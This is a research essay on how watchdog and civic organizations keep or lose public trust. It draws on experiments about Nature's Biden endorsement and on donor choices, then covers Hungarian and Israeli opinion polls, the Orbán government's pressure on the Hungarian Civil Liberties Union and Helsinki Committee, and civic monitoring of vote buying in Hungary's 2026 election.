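In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president of the United States. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how learning about the endorsement affected people's trust in the journal. The experiment ran in July and August 2021 with 4,260 Americans. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic and predicted that Biden would do better. The other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

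Among Trump supporters, trust that *Nature* was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. Biden supporters thought *Nature* slightly better informed, by 0.11 standard deviations, but no less biased. The endorsement apparently did not change opinions about which candidate was better at handling the pandemic or using scientific knowledge.

The distrust also affected behavior. While the Delta variant was spreading quickly, Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Respondents could choose any or none of the articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a large American hospital group), and news sites. About 23 percent of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 37 percent of those who had not. Reading about the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters'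 trust in American scientists generally, though by much less, at 0.13 standard deviations for being informed and 0.16 for being unbiased. Zhang doubts that an endorsement by a less famous journal would cause this wider damage. If the same thing can happen among watchdog groups, one group's endorsement could hurt others that had no say in it.

Before the experiment, Zhang asked respondents how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Among Trump supporters who thought it "not likely at all," trust fell two to three times as much as among those who were sure it had endorsed someone. This fits the earlier account of Bayes' rule, because people who already expect an endorsement learn little from hearing about one. A watchdog would therefore lose the most trust among people who still think it is neutral. Even if its staff believe government supporters already hate them, an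 endorsement can do harm, because some of those supporters have not made up their minds.

This experiment does not show how far a watchdog can criticize a government without losing credibility. The endorsement combined harsh criticism of Trump with support for Biden, and Zhang did not test the criticism alone. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, who found that scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating climate policies. Together, the two studies suggest that backing a policy is much safer than backing a candidate, but they used different speakers and subjects. The risk of criticizing a sitting president may fall somewhere in between.

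Distrust of *Nature* did not carry over to every claim attributed to it. Respondents also read a statement, credited to the journal, that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had just read about the endorsement were not significantly less likely to believe the statement, perhaps because they already had settled views on climate change. A watchdog reporting on an obscure change to court procedure would depend more on its reputation, because few readers have any other basis for judging the report.

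Zhang measured these effects once, immediately after the message, so the damage may have faded, but it was large for an experiment of this kind. Trust among Trump supporters fell by roughly as many standard deviations as mismatch shifted Israelis' perceptions (0.73 on the left and 0.92 on the right). The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a single endorsement could leave an organization with a good reputation in both parties with about as poor a reputation in one of them as a group openly aligned with the other.

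### Publishing the accounts

Governments that attack watchdogs often say that nobody knows who funds them. Watchdogs can respond by publishing full accounts, and Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025), in *Navigating Hostility*, found that this helps with at least one audience, Americans who give to charity. The study was a conjoint experiment. According to an earlier manuscript, *Why Donors Donate*, each of 1,016 people saw three international organizations described by randomly combined features, such as the issue they worked on, their main source of money and their relations with the government of the country where they worked. Respondents chose one to support, or none, and repeated the exercise 12 times with new combinations. With four options, a random choice would fall on any given organization 25 percent of the time.

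| Relations with the host government | Chosen if not financially transparent | Chosen if financially transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25% | 37% |
| Criticized by the government | 19% | 29% |
| Under government crackdown | 16% | 25% |

Financial transparency raised the chance that a donor would choose an organization by about 9 to 12 percentage points, depending on the organization's relations with the government. Donors were about as likely to choose a transparent organization facing a government crackdown as one that was not transparent but had friendly relations. Regular outside audits helped about as much as financial transparency, and donors were more likely to choose organizations with both than those with only one.

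In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, a crackdown lowered a group's chance of being chosen by donors by about 10 points, and criticism alone lowered it by 7. They had expected a crackdown to attract donors, on the theory that governments attack groups that do important work. They suggest that donors may worry that their money will go to legal fees, or may suspect that the group did something to deserve its trouble. Either way, an accusation at home can cost a group money from foreign donors who have no stake in its politics, which could make it harder to keep the lawyers and researchers it needs to answer the accusation.

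Donors also preferred organizations funded mainly by many small gifts. Compared with these, organizations that relied on government grants lost about 3.5 points, and those that relied on a few wealthy people lost about 4. Watchdogs therefore have a reason to look for small donors, but a Hungarian or Israeli government can still call the money foreign if those donors are American.

These findings apply to people who already give to charity. They may not extend to the general public, and are even less likely to extend to an incumbent's supporters. Donors want to know that a group will spend their money well, but a Fidesz or PiS voter wants to know whether it would treat the other party the same way, which audited accounts cannot show. The accounts can even be used to attack the group if they list a donor whom the government has spent years vilifying. Respondents also saw only a statement that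 a group "engages in transparency" or doesn't. They did not see any accounts or hostile press coverage of them.

Publishing accounts is still worth doing. Critics can fairly complain about a group that hides its donors, and if a hidden foreign grant is exposed, it will resemble the secret backing in Chow and Levin's experiment more than the ordinary funding in Efrat and Yair's. Disclosing a grant in advance should make it harder to present as a conspiracy, although neither experiment tested this directly.

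### Choosing who speaks

Experiments on COVID-19 vaccines give some idea of what happens when a partisan figure delivers a nonpartisan message. *Endorsements vs. information* found that in October 2020, about two-thirds of Americans who saw no endorsement intended to get a vaccine once one was available. An endorsement by Trump, then president, lowered that share by more than 9 percentage points and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government expert on infectious diseases, raised it by 5.5 points, and the effect did not differ by party. When respondents saw both endorsements, Fauci's canceled out both effects of Trump's.

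The same politician can persuade his own voters. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed short videos to 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched Trump endorse vaccination were 85 percent more likely than a comparison group to say they intended to get vaccinated, rather than that they did not. The sample was small, and when the videos appeared in the spring of 2021, Trump was out of office and vaccines were widely available. Still, the result resembles the effect of Republican officials on Republicans' acceptance of the 2020 election, described earlier.

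A watchdog that recruits a politician from the governing party should therefore consider who will hear the message. The politician may be the best messenger when the audience is mainly that party's voters. If the message goes to the whole country, the politician may put off people who don't support the party, though adding a nonpartisan expert might limit the damage. This advice rests on evidence about attitudes to a vaccine, and people may weigh a politician's word differently in a dispute over judges.

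Neither the vaccine experiments nor the correction experiments described earlier show whether a watchdog would improve its own standing by criticizing its own side. To test this, researchers would have to show government supporters such criticism and then ask whether they think the watchdog would judge every party by the same rules. They would also need to survey the watchdog's existing supporters, who might resent the criticism and stop donating or attending protests.

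## What opinion surveys show

Experiments can show that foreign funding makes people think slightly worse of a group, but not how many people trusted the group to begin with. Opinion surveys can measure that if they ask about that specific group. Most ask about civil society as a whole, which many people associate with charities, so the results can make watchdogs look more trusted than they are.

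### Approval of criticism in Hungary

Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest, and Civilizáció, a coalition of Hungarian civic organizations, have polled Hungarians four times since 2019. The results appear in Political Capital's *Civil szervezetek társadalmi megítélése* ("Public perceptions of civil organizations," 2020) and in reports of the same name from 2021, 2023 and 2025. The coalition has an interest in looking popular, but outside pollsters did the fieldwork. Medián surveyed 1,200 adults in 2019, and Závecz Research surveyed 1,000 in each later poll.

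Each time, respondents chose between two opinions. One was that civil organizations should draw attention to the failings of state bodies and the government. The other was that criticizing the state and the government is not their job.

| | Nov.–Dec. 2019 | Sept. 2021 | Sept. 2023 | Nov. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important to point out failings | 65% | 47% | 70% | 69% |
| Not their job | 27% | 36% | 30% | 31% |
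| Don't know or no answer | 8% | 17% | not reported | not reported |
| "Important," Fidesz voters | 60% | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| "Important," opposition voters | 76% | 56% | 73–85%, depending on party | 85% (Tisza) |

The last two reports include no "don't know" figure, so the fairest comparison leaves those answers out of the earlier years too. On that basis, approval was 71 percent in 2019, 57 percent in 2021, 70 percent in 2023 and 69 percent in 2025. Apart from the dip in 2021, approval hardly changed during six years in which the government was attacking its critics.

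The two sides' voters moved apart, however. Among people who gave an opinion, approval fell from 64 percent of Fidesz voters in 2019 to 47 percent in 2025. It was 81 percent among opposition voters in 2019 and 85 percent among Tisza voters in 2025, so the gap between the two sides grew from 17 points to 38. Some of this may reflect who was still voting for Fidesz by late 2025, less than five months before it lost power. If its more critical supporters had already left for Tisza, approval among the remaining Fidesz voters would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind.

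Smaller changes among Fidesz voters are hard to interpret. The 2023 poll included 302 of them, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Although 53 percent of them approved of criticism that year, the share among all Fidesz voters may have been below half, and the drop to 47 percent two years later could be due to chance.

In 2021, approval fell by 24 points among Fidesz voters and by 20 among opposition voters. Government propaganda does not seem to have caused the dip, since it should have affected Fidesz voters much more than opposition voters. Political Capital found smaller declines in how important people thought petitions and policy advice were, and guessed that the pandemic had made practical help seem more important than political activity. The change of pollster may also have contributed.

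### Why approval is not trust in a watchdog

A person can want civil organizations to point out the government's mistakes and still believe that the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights watchdog, does so only to help the opposition. The question's wording makes it easy for such a person to choose the favorable option, which assumes that the government's failings are real. Few people object to someone reporting a real failing. Disputes about watchdogs usually start over whether the government did anything wrong.

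Most respondents were probably not thinking of watchdog groups. When Political Capital asked 1,000 people in 2025 to name a civil organization, 55 named the Hungarian Maltese charity service, 40 the Red Cross, 40 the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and 14 the Helsinki Committee. Thirty-nine percent could not name any organization or activity. Before the question about criticism, respondents also saw or heard a definition of civil organizations that gave examples such as renovating a playground, giving food to the poor and providing free legal help against abuses by the state.

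In the 2019 and 2021 polls, interviewers read out the names of 11 organizations, including two watchdogs, and asked which counted as "civil." The share who said yes fell from 48 to 40 percent for the Civil Liberties Union and from 37 to 32 percent for the Helsinki Committee. Fidesz and opposition voters gave similar answers, from which Political Capital concluded that the names carried no negative associations when taken out of context.

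The question mostly measured whether a name sounds like a citizens' group, so that conclusion goes too far. In both years, the five organizations with "foundation" or "association" in their names ranked highest, with an animal shelter first. In 2019, only 41 percent classified the Red Cross as a civil organization, a smaller share than for the Civil Liberties Union, even though people named the Red Cross most often when asked for an example. Someone could easily classify the Civil Liberties Union as a civil organization and also think it works for the opposition.

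Figures on help from civil organizations are even less informative about watchdogs. In 2023, 44 percent of respondents said that a civil organization had helped them, a relative or an acquaintance in the previous three years, up from 16 percent in 2021. Political Capital and Civilisation Coalition's *Civic Poll 2023* (2023) attributes the increase partly to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and inflation, which left more people in need. Most of the increase came from help to acquaintances, which rose from 8 to 27 percent, while help to respondents themselves rose from 5 to 12 percent.

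By 2025 the total was back to 17 percent, and Political Capital now calls the 2023 result unusually high. Some of the fall may be real, since the two three-year periods overlap by less than a year. But the 2025 poll also replaced face-to-face interviews with telephone and online ones, and people's reports of their dealings with civil organizations are not very reliable. Some respondents said they had assigned 1 percent of their income tax to a civil organization, as Hungarian law allows, but their answers to another question implied they had no taxable income.

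Even if accurate, survey figures on civil organizations would mostly reflect their charitable work. In Hungary in 2025, Fidesz voters were more likely than Tisza voters to report receiving help (20 versus 13 percent), although they were much less willing to accept criticism of the government. Both groups thought it equally important for civil organizations to help people in need. They disagreed most about forcing change through strikes, blockades or civil disobedience, which 66 percent of Tisza voters and 21 percent of Fidesz voters considered important. A survey from November 2017 showed a similar divide between charity and politics. Mikecz (2020), in *Die Öffentliche Meinung und diskursive Gelegenheitsstrukturen für ungarische NGOs*, found that Hungarians thought highly of civil organizations but were less accepting of their political role than of their charitable one.

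### Foreign money and the 2025 transparency bill

Századvég, a Hungarian research organization, has produced much less favorable results. A Daily News Hungary headline, *Majority of Hungarians dislikes ‘organisations financed from abroad’, says government-close pollster*, describes it as close to the Orbán government. *Majority of Hungarians distrustful of foreign-backed NGOs*, also from Daily News Hungary, reports that in an earlier telephone survey of 1,000 adults, 56 percent trusted Hungarian-funded NGOs and 29 percent trusted foreign-funded ones. The article dates the fieldwork to 2–10 February but gives no year, so the survey may have come before or after the 2017 law on foreign-funded groups.

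The 27-point gap looks far larger than the small effect of foreign funding in the Israeli experiment. One likely reason is that Századvég asked the same people about both kinds of group, which invites a contrast. Another is that many Hungarians may have understood "foreign-funded" to mean the government's critics. Foreign-funded groups had the trust of 61 percent of people on the left, 31 percent in the center and 13 percent on the right. People on the right may also object more to foreign money itself, and the survey cannot separate that objection from distrust of the government's critics. Labels can produce even harsher answers. Daily News Hungary reports that 61 percent of people in another Századvég survey wanted to ban "pro-migration" NGOs.

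In May 2025 a Fidesz legislator introduced a transparency bill that would have let the government list and penalize foreign-funded groups it considered a threat to sovereignty. Two polls taken within weeks of each other seem to conflict on what the public wanted.

| | Századvég | IDEA Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | May 2025 | 31 May–6 June 2025 |
| Sample | 1,000 adults, by telephone | 1,500 adults, online |
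| Subject | Foreign funding of political groups and media | The bill and its penalties |
| Main result | 62% negative, 24% positive about foreign-funded "political organisations and activists" | 35% supported at least one of the penalties |

The IDEA results come from Telex's *Nearly two-thirds of population believes Hungary would no longer be democracy* (2025), which names no sponsor. Sixty-three percent of respondents said Hungary would no longer be a democracy if the bill passed. More than two-thirds of respondents said its purpose was to hinder independent media and NGOs critical of the government. About a fifth agreed with the bill's stated aims, and a quarter thought the Sovereignty Protection Office should be able to recommend groups for the list. Thirty-two percent supported making listed groups' asset declarations public, and 15 percent supported barring those groups from receiving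 the 1 percent tax assignments.

Both polls can be right, because Hungarians could dislike foreign-funded political groups and still oppose the bill to punish them. If 62 percent disliked such groups and 65 percent supported none of the penalties, at least 27 percent must have held both views. That figure is rough, since it combines two samples reached by different methods.

The wording also widened the difference between the results. Századvég asked about "political organisations," which implied that the groups were partisan. A respondent who valued the Civil Liberties Union for its free legal advice might still dislike foreign-funded political organizations. IDEA asked about specific penalties, which drew attention to the power the government would gain. IDEA's online sample may also have included too many people who follow politics closely, although it weighted the results to correct for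 differences in internet use.

Among Fidesz voters, 87 percent agreed with the bill's aims and 78 percent with the list. Telex also reports that 32 percent of them thought the aims reasonable but expected the bill's methods to do the country more harm than good. A watchdog could have persuaded some of these voters to oppose the bill without first convincing them that the group was nonpartisan.

Voters of Mi Hazánk, a far-right opposition party, rejected the bill almost as firmly as the public at large. Only 22 percent agreed with its aims, and 78 percent thought it was meant to silence the government's critics. Most of these voters probably have little sympathy for liberal NGOs, so their answers suggest that attitudes toward the government mattered more here than left-right ideology. Ideology mattered a great deal in the Israeli experiment, but that experiment did not ask about a bill proposed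 by a particular party.

### Whether the campaigns changed minds

Many Hungarians already doubted the independence of civil organizations when the government's conflict with them was beginning. In May 2014, the pollster Ipsos asked 1,000 people how independent various kinds of organization were from parties, politics and the state. *Válság és társadalmi innovációk survey* (Előd, Félix and colleagues, 2014) reports that 25 percent considered civil organizations independent and 33 percent considered them dependent. The other 42 percent chose the middle of the scale or did not know. Civil organizations still got the best average score of the six kinds, ahead of pollsters, businesses and the media.

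This question comes closest of the Hungarian ones to measuring nonpartisan standing, although it does not cover whether a group would treat every party alike. The Civic Polls did not repeat it, so they cannot show how much of today's distrust predates the campaigns.

By November 2017, after the government had passed its law on foreign-funded groups and begun calling watchdogs "Soros organizations," respondents favored stricter control of civil organizations, especially those with foreign money. Mikecz found that people who supported re-electing Fidesz were more likely to favor controlling foreign-funded groups, while people with higher incomes were more likely to favor controlling civil organizations in general. A single survey cannot show whether the government persuaded its voters or told them what they already believed.

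Donations from the same year suggest that attacks can turn some of the public against a group while rallying its supporters. According to Ökotárs' *Civil Society Organization Sustainability Index for Hungary In 2017*, an expert assessment, a significant part of the population had grown more suspicious of civil organizations. Taxpayers assigned these organizations 7.5 billion forints, down from 8.5 billion, largely because a new automatic tax return made it easy to forget to assign the money. Yet the Civil Liberties Union received more than the year before, which Ökotárs attributes to greater public attention.

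When Political Capital asked Hungarians about the conflict in 2025, 52 percent thought the government was hostile to civil organizations and 19 percent thought it was friendly. Fidesz voters split evenly, with 31 percent on each side and the rest in the middle. Of the Fidesz voters who saw hostility, 43 percent mainly blamed the organizations and 36 percent mainly blamed the government. Two-thirds of Fidesz voters also considered the work of civil organizations important. After more than a decade of conflict, the government had not turned its own voters against civil society as a whole. The Civic Polls did not measure whether it had turned them against the few watchdogs it attacked most.

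### Is "democracy" a party word in the United States?

American watchdogs often say they defend democracy. If voters associate that word with one party, the groups may sound partisan before they criticize anyone. Parra (2024), in *Nearly Nine in Ten Americans are Concerned About Threats to the Constitution*, reports a February 2024 poll of registered voters by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Asked which party they associated with "respecting election outcomes, no matter who wins or loses," 59 percent of respondents chose the Democrats and 41 percent the Republicans. The Democrats also led on protecting voting rights, 56 to 44 percent, and on fair elections, 55 to 45 percent.

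Eighty-three percent of Republicans were concerned about threats to democracy, nearly the same as the 85 percent of Democrats. More voters trusted President Biden and the Democrats than the Republicans to handle democracy, by 45 to 37 percent, but the Republicans led on protecting the Constitution, by 44 to 39. These leads are modest, but they suggest that a watchdog that talks about the Constitution may sound less Democratic than one that talks about democracy. The poll did not test this. Researchers would have to show people the same statement with one word or the other and ask how fair the speaker seemed.

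Changing the word would still leave Democrats and Republicans disagreeing over what counts as a violation. In a national survey of 4,500 people for the SNF Agora Institute's *Understanding Evolving Republican Attitudes Towards Democracy* (2025), 84 percent said American democracy was in crisis or facing serious challenges. But 96 percent of Democrats and only 18 percent of Republicans were confident that Biden had won the 2020 election. A Republican who believes that election was stolen and a Democrat who fears a third Trump term can both say democracy is in crisis, and each may blame the other's party.

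The survey also found that Republicans disagree about whether a president must obey the courts. "Constitution-first" Republicans, 34 percent of the party's supporters, believe the president must obey court decisions. "Trump-first" Republicans, 29 percent, think the president may ignore a ruling if he believes that doing so serves the nation. The remaining 36 percent, called "Party-first," are unsure. When a watchdog criticizes a president for defying a court, then, about a third of Republicans already agree with the rule it invokes and another third are undecided. But people who accept the rule may still distrust the watchdog, and these figures don't measure that trust.

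### Following the same people

The Hungarian polls questioned different people each time, so they cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. A panel survey in Israel can, because researchers questioned the same Jewish Israelis in March 2023, during the mass protests against the government's plan to limit the courts, and again in May. They analyzed answers from 498 people and did not sample ultra-Orthodox Jews or Arab citizens.

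In March and again in May, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the plan threatened democracy. Fifty-six percent gave the same answer both times, and only 10 percent moved by more than two points. Opponents of the plan averaged 6.1 and supporters 2.3. Two months of protest and public warnings did not persuade supporters, who saw slightly less of a threat in May than in March, perhaps partly because the government had paused the legislation in between.

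Opponents came from across the political spectrum and on average placed themselves in the center, so a watchdog that criticized the plan was speaking to more than the left. But each camp believed it was the majority. Supporters estimated that 51 percent of the public favored the plan and 32 percent opposed it, while opponents estimated that 54 percent opposed it and 31 percent favored it. A group that claimed to speak for the public would probably have seemed dishonest to the camp it disagreed with. The researchers attribute these patterns to motivated reasoning. However, supporters also valued majority rule more than opponents did, which could explain some of their support without any bias.

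An American panel survey shows how much approval of scrutiny can depend on who is in power. *Democracy Hypocrisy* (Goldman, Drutman and Pocasangre 2024) draws on YouGov surveys of the same people under two presidents. In 2019, with Trump in office, 65 percent of Republicans supported congressional oversight of the president. In 2022, with Biden in office, 92 percent of the same Republicans did. Their support for media scrutiny rose from 63 to 85 percent. Democrats' answers differed by only about 6 points between the two presidencies.

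Hungarian voters may react in the same way now that Fidesz is in opposition. If the next Civic Poll finds that far more than 47 percent of Fidesz voters want civil organizations to point out the government's failings, the most likely explanation will be that Tisza now governs. To learn whether these voters have come to trust a particular watchdog, pollsters would have to ask about it by name, then ask the same people again after it had sued the Tisza government.

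## Hungarian watchdogs under Orbán and after his defeat

The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU), founded in 1994, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, active since 1989, have now dealt with governments led by the Socialists, Fidesz and Tisza, so their record shows how they treat Fidesz's opponents in office. HCLU, for example, sued a Socialist prime minister about three years before Fidesz took power.

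### The police violence of 2006

In September 2006, Hungarians heard a leaked recording of Prime Minister Ferenc Gyurcsány telling fellow Socialists that they had lied to voters. Protesters gathered outside parliament, and a crowd attacked the state television headquarters. On 23 October, the fiftieth anniversary of the uprising against Soviet control, police used tear gas, water cannon and rubber bullets against rioters in central Budapest, near a large Fidesz rally. Videos showed officers mistreating people.

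People on the Hungarian right have since accused human rights groups of doing too little about it. HCLU has a web page called "Where was HCLU in 2006?", probably because people kept asking. HCLU expert Hegyi (2026) links to the page in a summary of the group's work on freedom of assembly.

HCLU and the Helsinki Committee did object quickly. On 22 September 2006, they wrote to the justice minister, the president of the Supreme Court and the deputy public prosecutor about the treatment of people arrested in the first riots. Of 35 suspects, 34 had gone into pre-trial detention for 30 days and one was under house arrest. HCLU's lawyers represented two of the detainees, young men who worked for drug-prevention organizations and had no criminal record. Readers commenting under the letter on HCLU's website complained that the groups were doing too much. One asked why the groups did not represent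 the people whose cars the rioters had damaged, and another thought the letter put public safety at risk.

The Helsinki Committee's first reaction to 23 October 2006 gives the critics a better case. *Helsinki Committee* (2006), an article published two days later by the Hungarian news magazine HVG, quotes the Committee's president, Ferenc Kőszeg, as saying that it "would be wrong to claim" that police had attacked peaceful protesters without reason. The Committee believed that the police had acted against rioters and that their actions were broadly legal, though they overreacted somewhat. In the same article, the constitutional lawyer István Szikinger blamed the police for turning the commemoration into a riot.

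Kőszeg was harsher two weeks later. In HVG's *Ferenc Koszeg* (2006), an interview from 9 November, he described a sense that the authorities were "taking revenge," though he also said that the violent groups drew strength from the feeling that Fidesz was behind them. Kőszeg had been a member of parliament for the Free Democrats, the liberal party that was governing with the Socialists in 2006, so a Fidesz voter had some reason to doubt the Committee's neutrality. But in the same interview, Kőszeg said that Budapest's city government, led by an old ally from the dissident movement, had no right to restrict demonstrations.

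HCLU criticized both the government and Fidesz. Its president, Balázs Dénes, said in HVG's *The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union responds* (2007) that the government-appointed inquiry had examined the protesters' motives more rigorously than the failings of the police. He called the police barrier around the square outside parliament illegal, but also condemned Fidesz for dismantling it, arguing that an illegal police action does not justify an illegal response. HCLU gave its opinion both to the official inquiry and to a rival one staffed by opposition lawyers. It sued Gyurcsány to obtain a study of the right of assembly, which it suspected the government would use as an excuse to change the law.

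The Hungarian Helsinki Committee kept working on the subject for years. Its *Mass police violence was not confined to 2006* describes a client whom police had kicked in front of a television camera. The client had to go to a civil court because prosecutors would not charge the officers who had stood by. The Committee also maintained that the closure of Parliament Square was unlawful. The police eventually conceded that the closure was disproportionate, according to the Committee's *Budapest Police acknowledge that restricting access to Parliament Square in 2006*.

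The claim that the groups did nothing is therefore false. The narrower claim that the Helsinki Committee was slow to condemn the policing of 23 October has some support, although the committee spoke before anyone had investigated. By Bayes' rule, HCLU's lawsuit against a Socialist prime minister should have counted heavily in its favor among Fidesz voters who knew about it, but the lawsuit was ten years old when Fidesz began its main campaign against foreign-funded groups.

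The riots also briefly changed who sought the Committee's help. András Kádár, its co-chair, recalled that the people who called in 2006 were not its usual clients and were astonished at how the police had treated them. Later the Committee became best known for defending asylum seekers, with whom few Fidesz voters identified. In a documentary about 2006, it tried to connect the two groups by arguing that the police violence that had shocked the country then was routine for Roma, prisoners and refugees. The right already regarded the police's conduct in 2006 as an abuse, so the film probably had a better chance of persuading right-wing viewers than one about the border alone.

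### How the pressure worked

Fidesz never banned either organization. Its governments instead made foreign funding look disreputable, and then passed laws that made it costly.

The 2017 law required groups that received more than 7.2 million forints (roughly €23,000) a year from abroad to register and carry a label. Groups that kept refusing risked fines and dissolution. The law exempted sports and religious organizations. The government said that the public had a right to know who was behind groups that tried to influence public life, that foreign donors could use such groups to pursue their own interests, and that openness would help prevent money laundering. HCLU and the Helsinki Committee refused to register.

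In June 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law violated the free movement of capital and the rights to privacy and association. The court accepted that openness about funding could be a legitimate aim, but objected that Hungary had treated every group above the threshold as a potential threat without showing that any real threat existed. Parliament repealed the law in 2021 and gave the State Audit Office the power to audit larger civic groups. By then the government had been presenting foreign support as a sign of disloyalty for four years, and a ruling from an EU court was unlikely to persuade voters who distrusted foreign influence.

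Government billboards and questionnaires mailed to every household accused George Soros of planning to settle migrants in Europe. The accusation started from the fact that his foundations had funded both HCLU and the Helsinki Committee. In 2018 parliament passed the "Stop Soros" laws, which made some kinds of help to asylum seekers a crime, and the EU Court of Justice ruled against them in 2021. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023) argued that an illiberal government always needs an enemy, and complained that state authorities refused to talk to civic groups at all.

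The government gave a more specific reason for the law that created the Sovereignty Protection Office in December 2023. During the 2022 election campaign, a movement led by the opposition's candidate for prime minister had received money from an American organization, Action for Democracy. Hungarian law already barred parties from taking foreign money, and the government said the movement had got around the ban. This was a fair reason to tighten campaign finance rules but a poor one to investigate organizations that had not run in the election. The office could demand documents and publish its conclusions, and the people it named could not appeal, though it could not impose fines.

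The office's investigations of Transparency International Hungary and Átlátszó became public in June 2024 (Hungarian Helsinki Committee 2024). In July 2025 it announced that it had identified 1,479 Hungarian recipients of European Commission project money and was monitoring about 500 of them for "political activity," according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*. It named the Helsinki Committee and Political Capital as parts of a "foreign-financed political pressure network," although the money came from the European Union, to which Hungary belongs and contributes.

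The 2025 transparency bill would have gone further by requiring groups on the government's list to get official permission to accept foreign money. Parliament never voted on it, but Fidesz did not withdraw it. *Monitoring Action for Civic Space* (2026), a country report by the civic-freedoms legal center ECNL, notes that leading party figures gave contradictory signals about the bill's future and that the threat remained. Even if the bill never passes, an organization has trouble hiring people when it doesn't know whether it can accept next year's grant.

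Much of the damage to civic groups was less visible. In *Stefania Kapronczay*, Gultasli's interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, Kapronczay says that potential partners withdrew. Schools and local governments, which needed the central government's approval for almost everything, stopped cooperating with civic groups. Businesses became reluctant to work with groups that criticized the government or dealt with contentious subjects. Before the 2022 election, operatives linked to the private intelligence firm Black Cube lured activists into fake job interviews, led them to say unflattering things about their sector, and released isolated sentences from the recordings. Kapronczay says there is a strong suspicion that people close to the government commissioned this. After the change of government, a video emerged in which a well-known educator of Roma children described being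 approached by the state secret service for information about civic organizations.

None of this required persuading voters. A head teacher who thinks highly of HCLU may still turn down its workshop for fear of losing the school's funding. Polls on trust would not measure that effect, but the group would still lose its chance to meet the pupils' parents.

### Clients, donors and a wider public

Both groups continued to help individuals for free. The Helsinki Committee gave free legal assistance to 2,588 people in 2025, according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2026). HCLU ran a legal aid service, and Hegyi reports that it represented Pride march organizers in court for years before the government banned the event in 2025.

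Legal aid gives people a reason to value a watchdog whatever they think of its politics. It probably has little effect on national opinion, because it reaches only a few thousand clients a year in a country with about eight million voters. The choice of clients also carries political meaning. Someone who has never met a Helsinki Committee lawyer may know the group only for helping refugees, and Fidesz worked hard to make that the best-known fact about it.

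Funding was a harder problem. HCLU's rules forbade it to apply for or accept money from the Hungarian state, and in 2007 most of its income came from foundations. This was good evidence of independence under a Socialist-led government, but under Fidesz it left HCLU relying on donors whom the government could call foreign. Support from Hungarians could reduce that reliance, and HCLU did gain from their tax assignments in 2017. The people who gave more after the government attacked HCLU were presumably not Fidesz loyalists, though, so HCLU could not use their support to rebut the charge of partisanship.

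Kapronczay, who was director of strategy at HCLU, says that HCLU built a constituency during these years, but warns that this was "not the typical experience." HCLU had enough money and staff to treat some of the attacks as a chance to rethink its methods and communication. Other groups closed under the pressure and paperwork. Because HCLU and the Helsinki Committee survived, anyone who studies only these two may credit their communication strategy with a success that owed as much to their budgets. A small organization that copies HCLU's campaigns without its reserves could still fail.

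Groups with fewer resources could share the work. Kapronczay recalls that early attempts at coalitions often failed, but that organizations eventually divided the tasks, with some handling advocacy while others mobilized citizens, dealt with the press or prepared legal responses. This protected weaker members, but it also made it easier for the government to describe dozens of separate organizations as one network.

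*Building Support for Civic Space*, a messaging guide for Hungarian civic groups, shows that the sector was trying to strengthen the commitment of supporters and "soft supporters" and win over the undecided. This is a sensible way to stop a bill, because a government may retreat if enough undecided voters object. It does much less for nonpartisan standing, which depends on the firm government supporters the guide leaves out.

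### Watching the 2026 election

Civic groups did their most ambitious local work of the period in poor villages where brokers bought votes or threatened voters. Kapronczay says the groups spent years looking for fraud inside polling stations before they understood that most of it happened outside. They first tried to disrupt the fraud outside at the 2019 local elections and expanded the effort in 2022.

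*Civic Mobilization to Defend Electoral Integrity in Hungary* (Folsz, 2026) reports that low-income voters, many of them Roma, received cash, food, firewood or drugs for voting for Fidesz. Mayors and employers could also threaten to take away their public jobs, welfare payments or even their children. Brokers got around the secret ballot by having voters photograph their ballots, or by claiming that voters could not read and going into the booth with them. Investigative journalists estimated that these practices had brought Fidesz 200,000 to 300,000 votes in earlier elections, and reported plans to raise the number to as many as 600,000 in 2026, when about 6.4 million people voted.

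A civic network called DE Action Community led the response. Its activists spent months identifying the brokers and where they operated. Local informants helped them, as did Mátyás Bódi, a data analyst who looked for suspicious patterns in past election results. Less than three weeks before the vote, DE released a documentary, *The Price of a Vote*, which had 2.2 million views by election day. Organizers spoke to brokers directly and wrote to mayors to tell them people would be watching.

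On 12 April, DE sent more than 2,400 trained volunteers to about 500 high-risk polling stations in some 150 localities. They filmed irregularities and avoided confrontations. When someone used an app to report vote buying, other volunteers went to the scene by motorbike. HCLU organized legal action over the offenses the volunteers recorded. DE also coordinated with the Tisza party, which ran its own monitoring program and sent another 2,000 volunteers to stations that DE had identified as high-risk.

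Folsz concludes that the operation was highly effective. In the targeted areas, Fidesz did significantly worse than expected, turnout was lower, and the sudden jumps in turnout that occur when brokers bus in voters largely disappeared. The turnout figures are the most persuasive evidence, because a general swing against Fidesz would not explain them. National turnout rose by more than nine points to 79 percent, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing from the pro-democracy network D-Hub. The number of votes the volunteers changed is harder to estimate, because DE chose stations that looked suspicious and so already differed from others, and because the film may have deterred brokers where no volunteer appeared.

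Whatever the exact number, people benefited from being able to vote without a broker standing over them. A watchdog that defends free elections has good reason to protect such voters, whichever party is buying votes.

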